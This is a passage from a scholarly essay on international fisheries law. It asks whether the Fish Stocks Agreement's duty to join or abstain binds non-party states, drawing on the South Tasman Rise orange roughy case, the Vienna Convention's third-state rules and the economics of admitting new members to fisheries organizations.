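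A lawyer could argue that the join-or-abstain rule was already custom, or nearly so, when the conference adopted it. In a 1974 dispute over British fishing off Iceland, the Court held that a duty to respect other states' rights and the needs of conservation had replaced the *laissez-faire* approach to high-seas fishing. Between 1992 and 1994, governments concluded regional treaties on North Pacific salmon, southern bluefin tuna and Bering Sea pollock, each with provisions on fishing by non-members. The 1993 FAO treaty obliged its parties to keep their vessels from undermining international conservation measures.

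These treaties show that the law was moving toward this rule, but not that the rule was already custom. As Rayfuse points out, the conference's chairman called the Agreement "bold and revolutionary", which would be an odd way to describe a summary of existing law. Rayfuse also cites Ellen Hey, another lawyer, who described a similar change in how governments thought about fisheries. Before the Agreement, the duty to cooperate was subject to a state's right of access, whereas the Agreement made the right of access subject to the duty. It is therefore easier to argue that the rule became custom afterwards, as states outside the Agreement began to follow it.

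When coastal and distant-water states began negotiating a fisheries organization for the southeast Atlantic in 1997, they built on the Agreement's language and concepts, although it was not yet in force. Angola, Poland and South Africa had not signed it, but they said they supported it and meant to join eventually. The southeast Atlantic draft also covered stocks that live entirely on the high seas, which the Agreement does not cover. In the western and central Pacific, negotiators copied long passages of the Agreement into their draft word for word, though several of their governments had not signed it either.

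China's membership of several regional organizations also supports this view. If China thought that non-parties were free to ignore these organizations, it could have stayed out and avoided their inspections of its fleet.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government may join an organization simply to secure a quota or a market. El Salvador applies to the western Pacific commission every year, which is good evidence that it wants its 29 days of fishing but does little to show that it believes it would otherwise have to keep out. Stronger evidence of customary law would come from a state that gave up fish, got nothing in return, and said that the law left it no choice, but governments rarely say that. According to Rayfuse, non-members' vessels were also still fishing in nearly every managed area in the years after 1995.

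The UN General Assembly has added some support for this view. Since the 2000s, its yearly resolutions on sustainable fisheries have urged states that fish these stocks, whether or not they are parties to the Agreement, to join the organization in charge or agree to apply its measures. But the Assembly only urges this, and it also calls on more states to join the Agreement, which would matter less if the Agreement's central rule already bound them. Argentina has repeatedly told the Assembly that nothing in the resolutions makes the Agreement obligatory for states that have not consented to it. These objections may protect Argentina even if a customary rule does emerge. Under the traditional doctrine, a state that objects consistently while a rule is forming is exempt from it, though Franckx notes that some scholars now question this doctrine.

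### Orange roughy on the South Tasman Rise

The case that comes closest to supporting this view took place in 1999 on the South Tasman Rise, an underwater plateau south of Tasmania that lies partly in Australian waters and partly under the high seas. In September 1997, fishermen found dense gatherings there of orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that may live for 150 years and does not breed until it is at least 20. A fleet can wipe out such a stock in a few seasons. Australian and New Zealand vessels took more than 2,000 tonnes by the end of the year.

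The two governments agreed on a limit of 2,100 tonnes for the season that began in March 1998. Rayfuse describes this as a moratorium, but *The South Tasman Rise Arrangement of 2000* (Molenaar 2001) gives a fuller account in which the closure came later. The 1998 deal lapsed in February 1999, and both fleets went on fishing while officials negotiated a new limit of 2,400 tonnes. By the time they agreed, the fleets had caught about 3,400 tonnes. New Zealand had taken almost three times its intended share because its government had no legal power to stop its vessels without a written agreement with Australia. The two ministers then exchanged letters closing the fishery until the end of February 2000.

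Four foreign vessels arrived in June, three from South Africa and one from Belize. On 1 July an Australian surveillance flight found two of the South African factory trawlers and the Belizean vessel fishing a spawning group about four nautical miles outside Australian waters. The two trawlers could take 300 tonnes a day, according to the Australian minister's statement in Scoop's *Vaile Slams Unregulated Fishing On Our Doorstep* (1999). At that rate they would have used up a year's limit in eight days.

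Australia had no power to remove the vessels, so it complained to their governments. It argued that the stock was fully exploited, that Australia and New Zealand were already managing it, and that other states therefore could not let their vessels fish there. By 6 July South Africa had asked its operator to stop. A second ministerial statement, *AUS: Halt To Unregulated Fishing* (Scoop, 1999), reported on 5 August that South Africa had revoked the vessels' licences and that Belize had struck its vessel off the register, but Rayfuse writes that South Africa amended the licences. All four vessels left, and Australia and New Zealand closed their ports to the catch.

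This is almost exactly what Article 17(2) would have required, but the Agreement was not in force and, as Rayfuse reports, none of Australia, New Zealand and South Africa had ratified it. South Africa had not signed it either, but still withdrew its trawlers from the high seas because two other states had closed a fishery by letter. Two states are enough to form an "arrangement", which the Agreement defines as a cooperative mechanism between "two or more States". The withdrawal could count as acquiescence, one way a treaty's rules may come to affect states that never joined it.

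Supporters would still need to know why South Africa gave way, and the record on this is poor. Serdy, writing from the Australian foreign ministry, records in *Schrödinger's TAC* that Australia's protests cited Articles 63(2), 117 and 118 of the Convention. South Africa was a party to the Convention, so its withdrawal fits the argument from the duty to cooperate better than it fits Orrego Vicuña's. When the Australian minister welcomed the outcome, he mentioned the Agreement as another source of obligations, but he did not explain how it could bind a state that had not joined.

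Even the argument from the Convention depended on a disputed fact. Article 63(2) applies only if the stock straddles the boundary of a coastal state's waters, and New Zealand, Australia's partner, denied at the time that this one did. Fishermen had never caught much more than 68 tonnes a year on the Australian side. A joint study in 1998 had supported Australia by finding no differences between the fish on the two sides of the boundary, but New Zealand accepted only after the incident that they were a single straddling stock.

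South Africa may also have had reasons unrelated to a legal duty. The two governments had hardly publicized the closure, and one of the flag states said it hadn't known about it. Molenaar suggests that the two flag states may have cooperated because they were unaware of the earlier arrangement, or because they recognized that their vessels were threatening the stock. South Africa had its own trouble with foreign boats catching Patagonian toothfish just outside its waters, and stood to gain from a precedent that coastal states could invoke. It also wanted a share of the orange roughy, and apparently asked to take part in the fishery not long after its trawlers left. It could have made that request because it believed the join-or-abstain rule applied to it, or because it had given up a few weeks' fishing in the hope of a quota.

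## The view that only consenting states are bound

The opposing view is that Articles 8 and 17 bind only the Agreement's 96 parties. Other states keep the freedom to fish, subject to their existing obligations under the Convention and customary law. On this view, Mexico may fish because it never agreed to stay out of any fishery.

### The rules on third states

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the general law on this. Five of its articles deal with third states, meaning states that are not parties to the treaty in question:

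- Article 34: the third-party rule covers rights as well as obligations, so a treaty creates neither without the third state's consent.
- Article 35: a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intended to create one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing.
- Article 36: a third state gains a right if the parties intended to give it one and it assents. The parties may presume that it assents until it indicates otherwise.
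- Article 37: once a third state has accepted an obligation, the parties normally need its consent to change or cancel it. They may not withdraw a right that they meant to be irrevocable without the third state's consent.
- Article 38: none of this prevents a treaty rule from binding a third state as custom.

A state can therefore acquire a right by staying silent, but not a duty. A non-party that ignores Article 17(2) of the Agreement for thirty years has not accepted it, even if it receives repeated complaints.

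As Rayfuse points out, the Agreement is consistent with the rule that only consenting states are bound when it is applied to its own parties. When Belize joined, it agreed in writing to respect limits set under regional treaties it had not signed. It also gained a right to join the organizations that set those limits if it has a real interest in the fishery. El Salvador gives the same kind of written consent in its yearly application to the western Pacific commission, but only for that organization.

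Some lawyers find Article 35 too strict. Christine Chinkin, whose book on third parties Rayfuse cites, accepts that Article 34 reflects custom but doubts that Article 35's requirement of written acceptance does, since states also bind themselves by other means, such as unilateral declarations. If Chinkin is right, a minister's public promise to keep trawlers at home might be enough to bind a state, though the promise would still have to come from that state.

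### Why the drafters left out objective regimes

The International Law Commission considered going beyond consent. Gerald Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor as rapporteur, wrote in 1960 that a state has a general duty to respect lawful arrangements that other states make among themselves, provided these do not infringe its own legal rights. Fitzmaurice based this duty on the need for order, not on "some mystique attaching to certain types of treaties". The duty is of little use to a fisheries organization, because a closed fishery would infringe the outsider's right to fish.

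Waldock's draft article on objective regimes went further, and several members of the commission criticized it. The commission doubted that governments would accept it. It also thought that two other rules were enough and went "as far as is at present possible": parties could create rights for states generally, and a treaty rule could become custom.

Waldock had left out the high seas because his regimes depended on the consent of the state with authority over the place. A state that owns a canal can open it to all shipping by treaty and set conditions, which a foreign ship must accept if it enters. No state can set such conditions as owner of the high seas. Waldock thought a treaty on the high seas might still come to bind everyone, but by a different legal process, and the obvious candidate is custom.

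### Testing the Agreement

Rayfuse tested Orrego Vicuña's claim against three theories, using a classification by the German lawyer Bruno Simma. The first relies on the law of treaties and fails because the Vienna Convention requires consent. The Agreement does better under the second, the legislature theory of McNair and Klein, because it meets that theory's general-interest condition.

Parts of the Agreement would make little sense if it already bound every state. Article 33 requires parties to encourage other states to join. Article 41 lets a state apply the Agreement provisionally before it enters into force. Other articles provide for ratification and withdrawal, and for a conference to review whether the Agreement is adequate. Rayfuse also doubted that the drafters meant to give every existing organization power over non-members, because many organizations lacked the minimum powers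 and procedures that the Agreement itself requires.

Rayfuse also considered it decisive that states had objected. Under the legislature theory, silence counts as consent, but several delegations protested strongly in the last days of the conference, and some governments made declarations when they signed.

How much this proves depends on what the states objected to. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 August 1995* (1995) records strong feelings on both sides about areas of high seas surrounded by a single country's waters. China's declaration on signing in 1996 was about boarding. It insisted that inspectors enforcing the rules with a flag state's permission must stay within that permission and may use force only against crew members who violently obstruct them. A government can hold these positions and still accept that outsiders must keep out of a managed fishery. The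 declarations by Austria, Spain and the United Kingdom on the freedom of the high seas are more relevant, but all three states later ratified.

The other point was a statement by the conference's chairman, Satya Nandan of Fiji. On 3 August, Japan asked whether "flag States" in Article 20(7) and "inspecting States" in Article 21(14) included non-parties. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 August 1995* (1995), Nandan replied that it was clear from the context in both cases that "States" meant "States Parties". Rayfuse cites this bulletin but describes the reply more broadly, as an understanding that the enforcement provisions would apply only to parties, however those provisions were worded.

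The bulletin's account does not mention Articles 8 or 17, and Nandan's reasoning does not obviously extend to them. Articles 20(7) and 21(14) refer to "States Parties" or a "State Party" elsewhere in the same paragraph, while Article 17 never uses the term. The statement is therefore weaker evidence about the duty to join or abstain than Rayfuse suggests.

Nandan's answer still weakens Orrego Vicuña's side, which relies on the drafters' choice of the word "States". If the drafters meant only parties when they wrote "States" in two places, the word alone cannot show that they claimed power over all states in a third. His answer also seems to narrow Article 20(7), whose wording covers offending vessels under any flag. If "flag State" there means a party, members that want to act against a Mexican vessel have to rely on Article 33 instead.

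On the same day, Nandan told reporters that parties could now deter non-parties from undermining conservation measures, and that fisheries would no longer be a free-for-all. Such deterrence is consistent with the consent view, because a party can close its ports to a vessel even if the flag state has not breached any obligation.

The third theory is that later practice could turn the Agreement's rule into custom. In 2000 Rayfuse thought it was too early to say, but did not rule it out.

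### Consent article by article

Franckx came to a similar conclusion by examining the Agreement's main innovations one at a time. He separated two questions that other lawyers had tended to treat as one. The first is whether Belize, as a party to the Agreement, must respect the limits of an organization it has not joined. It must, but this is no exception to the third-party rule, because Belize agreed to it in advance. The second is whether Mexico, which is not a party, must also respect those limits. Franckx thought it did not have to.

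The literature that Franckx reviewed was divided, but less neatly than he suggests. Peter Örebech, Ketill Sigurjonsson and Ted McDorman wrote in 1998 that an obligation in the Agreement applies to a non-party only if it has become customary law. They accepted that some articles seemed designed to create duties for non-parties, but argued that "mere semantics cannot overcome the principle". Franckx contrasted them with José Antonio de Yturriaga, a Spanish diplomat, who wrote that the boarding rules in Articles 21 and 22 seem to ignore the third-party rule.

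De Yturriaga, however, was complaining that the drafters had overstepped the law. He did not think that non-parties must obey the agreement. He and Örebech's group agree that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Franckx answered the complaint by pointing out that Article 21 lets inspectors board only the vessels of "another State Party".

The writers who actually disagree with this view appear in Franckx's footnotes. The German lawyer Jost Delbrück seems to have regarded the whole Agreement as creating obligations towards all states, and a 1998 article by E. deLone on Atlantic tuna stated flatly that non-parties may not fish in an organization's area.

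To argue that Article 8(4) was not customary law, Franckx relied on a case from August 1999. Australia and New Zealand had asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for urgent orders against Japan over southern bluefin tuna. The three were then the only members of the organization that managed the fish, and the tribunal noted that outsiders had considerably increased their catches. Franckx reasoned that if Article 8(4) had been custom, the judges could have suggested that the members exclude those outsiders. Instead, the judges told the members to make further efforts to reach agreement with the outsiders, and none of them hinted at exclusion.

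This is useful evidence, but the outsiders were not before the tribunal and the dispute was about Japan's fishing. The judges had to issue urgent orders, so they had good reason not to rule on anyone else's obligations.

Franckx also doubted that the Agreement's rules would become custom, because custom is poorly suited to detailed technical rules. This argument is convincing for the duties in Article 18 to keep vessel records and mark fishing gear. It is less convincing for Article 8(4), which is a single, easily understood sentence.

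Franckx advised governments that had difficulties with the Agreement to seriously consider not joining it, and said that only wide ratification could spread its new rules. At the time, 24 states had ratified, and he counted only four major fishing nations among them: the United States, Norway, Iceland and Russia. Ratification has since gone better than he expected. But his advice shows the main drawback of the consent view, which is that free riders can stay outside the Agreement under the law of treaties.

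### Objecting while a rule is forming

A customary rule can bind a state without its signature, but a state that objects while the rule is forming can be exempt. This exemption is known as the persistent objector rule, and the International Law Commission restated its conditions in 2018. The state must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. A state is bound if it never objects or first objects after the rule exists.

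Jonathan Charney, an American critic of the rule, thought it had little practical use because objectors eventually give in to diplomatic pressure. Franckx answered that the states with nuclear weapons have kept up their objections to a ban without difficulty. But those governments believe their security is at stake. Few governments would resist pressure as firmly over tuna, so Charney's point may be stronger for fishing than for weapons.

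Argentina is the best candidate among the non-parties. It regularly tells the General Assembly that it rejects the Agreement's obligations, and adds that international law does not allow fisheries organizations or their members to take measures against the vessels of states that have neither joined nor agreed. These statements meet all three conditions rather well. Venezuela, which has joined neither the Convention nor the Agreement, has similarly told the Assembly that their rules do not bind it as customary law, except those it has expressly recognized.

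China is harder to classify. In its 1996 declaration, it clearly objected to some ways of enforcing the rules at sea, but a state is exempt only from the rule it objects to, so objecting to how inspectors use force would not excuse China from a customary duty to stay out of a fishery. China and Argentina have also signed the Agreement, and under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not ratify. Some lawyers would read that as a duty not to wreck a managed stock. This is much less than a duty to join or abstain, and it does not apply to Mexico or Peru, which never signed.

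### What non-parties have done

There are few clear cases of a non-party protesting when foreign inspectors boarded its trawler, as it presumably would if it believed it was free to fish. There are also few clear cases of a non-party calling its trawler home and saying why, as it would if it believed it was bound.

Organizations have given non-parties little reason to protest about boarding. Rayfuse found no sign by 2000 that they had used their boarding schemes against non-members. Members of the North Pacific's salmon commission had acted against boats from China, a non-member, that were illegally using driftnets (long nets that hang in the open sea). But China had consented to this in a memorandum with the United States. In the western Pacific, inspectors must still ask permission before they board a non-member's vessel. This practice is evidence for the consent view because the states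 that follow it have the strongest interest in denying that they need permission.

Blacklists are harder to interpret. Urrutia (2018), in *Combating Unregulated Fishing Through Unilateral Trade Measures*, describes the *Asian Warrior*, one of six vessels that fished for Antarctic toothfish for more than a decade, disregarding the regional rules. Between 2003 and 2018 it changed its name 17 times and flew the flags of at least nine countries, including Tanzania, Indonesia and North Korea. The changes of flag suggest that no government was willing to keep defending the ship's right to fish. But a government can drop a foreign-owned vessel from its register without accepting that the vessel broke any law, and the owner may have changed flags before the government acted.

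The European Union made the clearest legal claim against non-parties in November 2012, when it warned Togo and Cambodia that it might list them as uncooperative, which would shut their vessels' catch out of its market. Neither country was a party to the Agreement or belonged to the organizations concerned. At least 11 Togolese vessels were on those organizations' blacklists, and two Cambodian vessels had fished in Antarctic waters in 2010.

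A state can usually refuse imports without accusing anyone of breaking international law, as long as it respects its trade agreements. But the EU's regulation allows it to list a country only if that country has failed in its duties under international law, so the European Commission had to identify a breach. It accused Togo of failing "to comply with RFMO conservation and management measures", although Togo had never agreed to any. It relied mostly on the Convention's articles on flag states and cooperation. Cambodia had not yet joined the Convention, so the Commission argued that the articles on navigation, which include the flag state's duties, were customary international law.

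Urrutia argues that these accusations make sense only if the duty to cooperate now includes respecting the organization's measures, and that the Agreement was the first general treaty to recognize that duty. If so, the EU was treating the Agreement's rule as general law without fully acknowledging it. The accusations are better evidence of custom than a port closure, because the EU claimed that a legal duty existed and could back the claim with its control over access to one of the world's largest fish markets.

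The EU lifted its warning to Togo in October 2014, while Cambodia was still on the list in July 2018. The two countries' full replies are not public, so it is unclear whether Togo accepted that it had a legal duty or only wanted to keep its export market.

### What would show that the rule is custom

Urrutia's doctoral thesis, *Unregulated fishing on the high seas* (2022), goes further than his earlier article, which left open whether a customary rule was emerging. Urrutia examined how organizations made claims on non-members and whether those states accepted, acquiesced or protested. He concluded that a duty to cooperate through fisheries organizations is "emerging as custom" and already has some effect beyond the treaties. However, a court could not yet simply apply an emerging rule to Peru.

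In 2001 the FAO's members also adopted a plan of action that classed fishing by non-members' vessels that went against an organization's measures as "unregulated", a separate category from "illegal" fishing. Under the plan, some unregulated fishing may not violate international law. It would have been odd for governments to agree to this wording if customary law already prohibited all such fishing. States reused the plan's definitions in their 2009 treaty on port measures.

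Custom is particularly hard to prove here because of the evidence it requires. In its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, the International Court of Justice required state practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. The Court drew no conclusion about custom from the conduct of states that were, or would soon be, parties to the treaty, since they were presumably just applying it.

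By that standard, most restraint on the high seas is weak evidence that the rule binds non-members. If South Korea keeps its boats away from a stock, it may be doing so because it is a party to the Agreement. If China observes a tuna limit in the western Pacific, it does so as a member of the commission that manages the fishery. Useful evidence has to come from states outside both the Agreement and the organization in charge. As more states ratify, the rule becomes more effective, but fewer states remain whose conduct could show that it binds non-members.

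If a handful of non-parties refused to license boats like the Mexican longliner near Fiji, and said the law required them to refuse, that would be stronger evidence of custom than another decade of Assembly resolutions. A non-party could also provide such evidence by writing the ban into its fisheries law and giving the same reason, or by accepting as lawful the arrest of one of its trawlers for fishing a closed stock. If Mexico licensed the boat, openly cited its freedom to fish and drew only complaints about the state of the tuna, the case for custom would be weaker than it is now.

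For now, the consent view is stronger on Articles 8(4) and 17(2), though Mexico would still have a duty to cooperate under the Convention. Its position would be much better if it had asked to join the organization and been offered no share of the catch.

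## The view that the rules shut out newcomers unfairly

Suppose Mexico asks to join, and the members reply that they have already divided up the whole catch. Mexico's boats will stay in port whether it joins without a quota, applies the measures without a quota, or stays away. Serdy (2011), in *Postmodern International Fisheries Law, or We Are All Coastal States Now*, argued that much of fisheries law now works like this. The old dispute between coastal states and distant-water fleets has given way to one between states already in a fishery and states that want to enter it. Most of the states already in the fishery share some responsibility for depleting the stock.

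Serdy accepts that organizations need rules to limit entry, and thinks Articles 8 and 17 come close to supplying them. But he objects that members apply these articles as if a newcomer could cooperate only by staying out. His paper's title refers to distant-water states that now claim the privileges of coastal ones. In the southern bluefin tuna dispute, for example, Japan argued that a provision exempting coastal states' conservation decisions from compulsory proceedings also covered other states' decisions.

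### The abstention doctrine

Serdy compares the members' position to a doctrine that the United States promoted in the 1950s, mainly to keep Japanese boats away from North American salmon. Japan negotiated a fisheries treaty with the United States and Canada in late 1951, while still under Allied occupation, and signed it in May 1952. It agreed to abstain from fishing certain stocks of salmon, halibut and herring. American diplomats then tried to turn this bargain into a general rule. A state that had not recently fished a stock would have to keep out if three conditions held:

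- heavier fishing would not produce a substantially larger sustainable catch;
- the states already fishing the stock limited their catch by law, to keep the stock at its most productive level or restore it;
- those states were studying the stock scientifically.

The United States failed to get the doctrine into the 1958 convention on high-seas fishing. Shigeru Oda, a Japanese lawyer who later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, called the doctrine "completely contrary to the concept of freedom of the high seas" and compared it to acquiring land by occupying it for long enough.

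According to Serdy, the old doctrine would at least have required the states it protected to rebuild depleted stocks to the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Current law requires this too, but today's members are collectively unwilling to do it, even though they want newcomers to abstain. Serdy nevertheless rejects the scholar Y. Tsuru's 2004 claim that the Agreement itself revives abstention. The text admits newcomers that cooperate, and he blames the governments that apply it.

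Serdy also thinks this conduct is slowing the rule's development into customary law. A non-party might accept a duty to cooperate with an organization that would let it in, but it has less reason to accept a duty whose content the members decide to their own advantage. But Serdy also observes that the arguments for exclusion now meet little resistance. This could help the rule become custom, because a court could take the excluded states' silence as acceptance if it lasts long enough.

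### Getting in

Entry to an organization depends on a "real interest" test that the Agreement does not define. Chile proposed adding the word "real" in July 1995, days before the conference ended. Molenaar (2000), in *The Concept of "Real Interest"*, reasoned that the phrase must cover states now fishing the stock and the coastal states next to it, because Article 8(3) obliges those states to join or apply the measures. It is unclear whether the phrase also covers states that used to fish the stock and want to return, states that have never fished it but would like to, or states that only want to protect it.

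Orrego Vicuña would have admitted only states with significant fishing operations in the region at the time. Örebech, Sigurjonsson and McDorman held that members must offer newcomers "a just and reasonable share" of the catch. Negotiators in the northwest and southeast Atlantic tried and failed to agree on a definition in the late 1990s.

A narrow test like Orrego Vicuña's gives a state that wants to join an incentive to start fishing first. The governments negotiating the western Pacific tuna convention tried to prevent this in September 1999 by resolving to admit no more participants to the talks and agreeing that the future commission's members would disregard anything non-members caught in the meantime. Three months later a Spanish company bought access to Kiribati's waters for 14 vessels, which strengthened the European Union's claim to a real interest. The EU asked for full participation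 in April 2000 but remained an observer. The draft convention admitted later applicants only if every member agreed, which is hard to reconcile with Article 8(3)'s ban on entry terms that exclude states with a real interest.

The Pacific talks do not fully fit Serdy's account. Many of the governments shutting out newcomers were small island states whose waters hold much of the tuna, and foreign fleets had taken most of the catch. Papua New Guinea complained that newcomers were diluting its interests as a resource owner. Papua New Guinea had a better claim to priority than a distant-water state that had only been fishing there for decades.

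Members can also make it hard to become a cooperating non-member. When Senegal applied to the western Pacific commission for cooperating status in 2006, the members had the commission's director write a letter "advising Senegal to remove all its vessels from the Convention Area". In 2008 some members raised illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing when debating another application. Serdy objected that an applicant cannot have fished illegally if no rule of the commission bound it. He added that its catch was unlikely to be unreported, because it had to submit full catch data with its request. The fishing could be unregulated, but the applicant was asking to be regulated. He also asked how an applicant could "comply" with measures that applied only to members and existing cooperating non-members.

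### Getting a quota

Joining an organization does not guarantee any fish. Article 10(i) obliges members to agree on how they will accommodate the fishing interests of new members, and Article 11 lists what they must take into account when they decide a newcomer's rights:

- the state of the stock and how heavily states already fish it;
- the interests, fishing patterns and practices of new and existing members;
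- what each has contributed to conservation, data and research;
- the needs of coastal communities that depend mainly on the stock;
- the needs of coastal states whose economies depend overwhelmingly on living marine resources;
- the interests of developing states in the region whose waters also contain the stock.

The article does not weight these factors or set a minimum share. Members that discuss all six and then offer a newcomer nothing have arguably complied. Molenaar reads the text as allowing membership without a quota, although he had in mind states that join only to protect the fish.

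In practice, organizations have mostly divided quotas according to past catches. In September 1999 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) adopted a resolution stating that its stocks were "fully allocated" for the foreseeable future. New members could expect little beyond new fisheries and a small common quota labelled "Others". The United States had proposed wider sharing if the stocks recovered, but most members wanted to keep the benefits of recovery as a reward for their restraint. As Molenaar points out, these states had also profited from the heavy fishing that made the stocks collapse.

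South Korea had already joined NAFO and received a quota of 69 tons, less than 1% of the 9,000 tons a year that its boats had averaged in the northwest Atlantic before it joined. The collapse of the stocks would have forced a large cut on any fleet, but Korea was dissatisfied enough to hint that it might withdraw. It later refused to join the southern bluefin tuna commission until it had negotiated an acceptable share. Serdy suggests that its treatment by NAFO may have been the reason.

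Relying on past catches also penalizes states that stop fishing. Norway built up a tuna fishery in the 1950s and ended it in 1986, when the fish stopped migrating to its waters. In 1998, with tuna back in neighbouring waters, Norway was studying whether they might return to its own. If a gap in its catch record weakens a state's claim, a cautious government will keep fishing even when the stock needs to recover. Serdy warned that states that kept fishing could use the extra catches to claim a larger share.

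### The Atlantic tuna commission's criteria

The most serious attempt to replace past catch as the main test was in the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas. So many governments disliked its quota shares that in 1998 it set up a working group on allocation, which met four times between May 1999 and November 2001. Molenaar found that there was no broad support there, unlike in NAFO, for reserving the benefits of a recovery for existing members, because delegates recognized that those members shared responsibility for depleting the stocks.

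Brazil presented a proposal, backed by 17 other states and entities, that would have counted responsibility for overfishing as a factor in allocation. A long record of large catches might then weaken a state's claim. The EU and Japan were willing to offer "cooperation quotas" to attract outsiders. The EU and the United States wanted newcomers to show that they could enforce the commission's rules before receiving a share. This condition is sensible, because a flag state that cannot count its vessels' catch cannot keep them within a quota, but Norway can meet it more easily than Senegal can.

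The working group finished its list of criteria in Murcia in November 2001. The list includes past catches and the interests of coastal communities and developing states, but does not rank them. The commission's panels, which each handle a group of stocks, were to apply the criteria gradually. The criteria gave developing states better arguments but did not specify how many tonnes any of them could expect. Within two years, members were again arguing over bluefin and southern albacore.

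A newcomer can still sometimes gain a share by fishing without one, as Iceland did with northeast Atlantic mackerel. Iceland caught very little mackerel until the stock spread into its waters in the mid-2000s, but by 2008 it was taking more than 100,000 tonnes a year without the agreement of the states that had traditionally shared the stock. In June 2024 Norway, the United Kingdom and the Faroe Islands agreed on a division that left out both Iceland and the EU. Iceland joined them in a new deal in December 2025, while the EU stayed outside. The four set a limit of about 299,000 tonnes for 2026, although scientists had advised about 174,000. Years of fishing without an agreed share helped Iceland get one, but it also had the advantages of being a coastal state and having the fish in its own waters, which a Belizean company on the high seas would not have.

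### What a rejected state may do

Molenaar argued that when members of a fisheries organization shut out a newcomer, they may free it from the Agreement's main duty. Suppose Belize, a party to the Agreement, asks to join an organization and the members refuse because Belize has no record of fishing the stock. If Belize has a real interest, the refusal breaches Article 8(3). The members then arguably cannot hold Belize to Article 17(2), which bars it from licensing boats to fish the stock. They would have no justification for boarding those boats or taking other steps to deter them.

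Members could answer that Belize can agree to apply the measures without joining. But if the measures reserve the whole catch for members, Belize would be agreeing not to fish. Molenaar considered agreeing without joining useful only in special situations, such as when the organization's treaty does not allow the state to join.

He concluded only that a rejected state could ignore the measures "at least partially", and the Convention would still require Belize to cooperate and conserve the stock. A modest, well-monitored catch would be much easier to defend than a fleet of twenty trawlers. The argument is also weaker if the members admit Belize and offer it 50 tonnes. Belize would then have to show that the offer was discriminatory or that the members had ignored Article 11, and a small quota in a depleted fishery does not prove either.

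Molenaar found no good reason to use real interest as a general bar to membership. States could let companies combine quotas that members might consider inefficiently small, and members can reform the procedures of an organization that may be hard to run because of its size. He thought members' main motive for excluding newcomers was resentment at having to accept smaller shares. He also cited the International Court of Justice's 1974 judgment on fishing off Iceland, which held that one state's preferential rights could not extinguish the rights of others. On this view, organizations should admit newcomers and settle their claims when dividing the catch.

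### The new member problem

Some economists think that admitting newcomers on these terms could destroy the cooperation that makes a stock worth sharing. Veijo Kaitala and Gordon Munro described this "new member problem" in 1997. Before a state gives up fish to rebuild a stock, it compares what it expects to earn with and without cooperation. If newcomers can wait until the stock has recovered and then claim a free share, the founders may expect to earn less by cooperating, and so have no reason to begin. In the earlier three-state example, admitting one equal newcomer for free would cut each member's profit from 300 to 225, which is what each would earn by fishing alone.

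FAO's *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks* (2004), which Munro co-wrote, applies the same reasoning to free riders who never join. The southern bluefin tuna commission's three founders had some early success after its creation in 1994, but extensive fishing by outsiders then surprised them and helped bring the commission close to breakdown. Members can therefore have a reason beyond simple greed to guard a recovery. As Serdy acknowledges, the economists' case for NAFO's policy is that members will not limit their catches enough if they must share the gains.

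Pintassilgo tested how large this threat is in *The New Member Problem in the Cooperative Management of the Northern Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*. He simulated the eastern Atlantic stock over 50 years and grouped the commission's members into the EU, distant-water states and other coastal states. At a discount rate of 4%, the best joint plan was to stop fishing for five years and then catch 40,000 tonnes a year. Newcomers arrived when fishing resumed, obeyed the rules and took part of the longline quota. Distant-water states lost the most because they held most of that quota. If any member broke the agreement, all of them stopped cooperating.

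| Newcomers' share of the longline quota | Distant-water states' payoff, judged at the start ($ million) | Their payoff, judged after the five-year closure ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 503.3 | 635.0 |
| 10% | 453.0 | 571.5 |
| 30% | 352.3 | 444.5 |
| 50% | 251.7 | 317.5 |
| 90% | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Cooperation breaks down | 30.2 | 385.8 |

At the start, the stock is so depleted that distant-water states do better by cooperating even if newcomers will take 90% of the longline quota. Once the stock has recovered, fishing without restraint pays much more, so distant-water states would gain by breaking the agreement if newcomers took more than about 39% of that quota. The EU and the other coastal states would still prefer to cooperate at every newcomer share in the table.

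These results support limiting newcomers' shares but not excluding newcomers altogether. A 10% share costs the distant-water states some money, but even a 30% share doesn't make it worthwhile for them to leave. Serdy also cites the economist E. Li's observation that relatively few states have entered any given fishery, even when it was open to all. Newcomers would be a greater threat if a dozen states arrived together, or if members expected each concession to attract another applicant.

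### Waiting periods and buying in

Economists have studied two remedies that five coastal states, including Canada and New Zealand, proposed in a draft convention in 1993. Under a waiting period, a newcomer joins at once but gets no benefit from the fishery for some years. Under "transferable membership", the members declare the stock fully used, and a newcomer can fish only by taking over a share that a member gives up, presumably for a price.

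Kaitala and Munro doubted that making newcomers wait would do much, and Pintassilgo found that it protected members but did not generally stop newcomers from free riding. The newcomer still gets its share for nothing, but later. At a 4% discount rate, a ten-year wait reduces the present value of a permanent, constant income by only about a third. The final Agreement has no waiting period. Serdy suspects that governments dropped the idea because they wanted fish immediately.

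Buying in worked much better in the simulation. A properly run scheme fully protected the members' agreement because a newcomer had to pay for its share of the recovery. Kaitala and Munro expected distant-water states to be the sellers because they can move their fleets elsewhere, while coastal states were unlikely to give up their places. New Zealand has had a comprehensive domestic system of tradable quotas since 1986, and Australia, Canada and Iceland have also introduced tradable quotas.

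International organizations have been much less willing to allow such sales. Molenaar reports that all the participants in the Atlantic tuna commission's April 2000 talks agreed to prohibit quota trading, and the 2001 criteria include a ban. The EU did not want newcomers to claim quotas just to sell them, and Brazil objected to states holding quotas they did not fish. Members have since transferred small amounts of north Atlantic swordfish quota to one another with the commission's approval, but a newcomer cannot simply buy a share. NAFO experimented with chartering in 2000, but limited each member to one vessel a year for at most six months.

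In a later book on new entrants, Serdy recommended more quota trading, along with compulsory dispute settlement to make states moderate their claims. Trading would let newcomers buy quota from states with too many boats. It would also reward past overfishing, since the states with the most quota to sell are often those that fished most heavily. Senegal might have to pay Japan or Spain for fish that no state owned. Trading would be easier to defend if members first gave developing coastal states a free share under Article 11. But newcomers would not buy quota if they could fish just as profitably without it.

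## The view that port and market closures bring outsiders in

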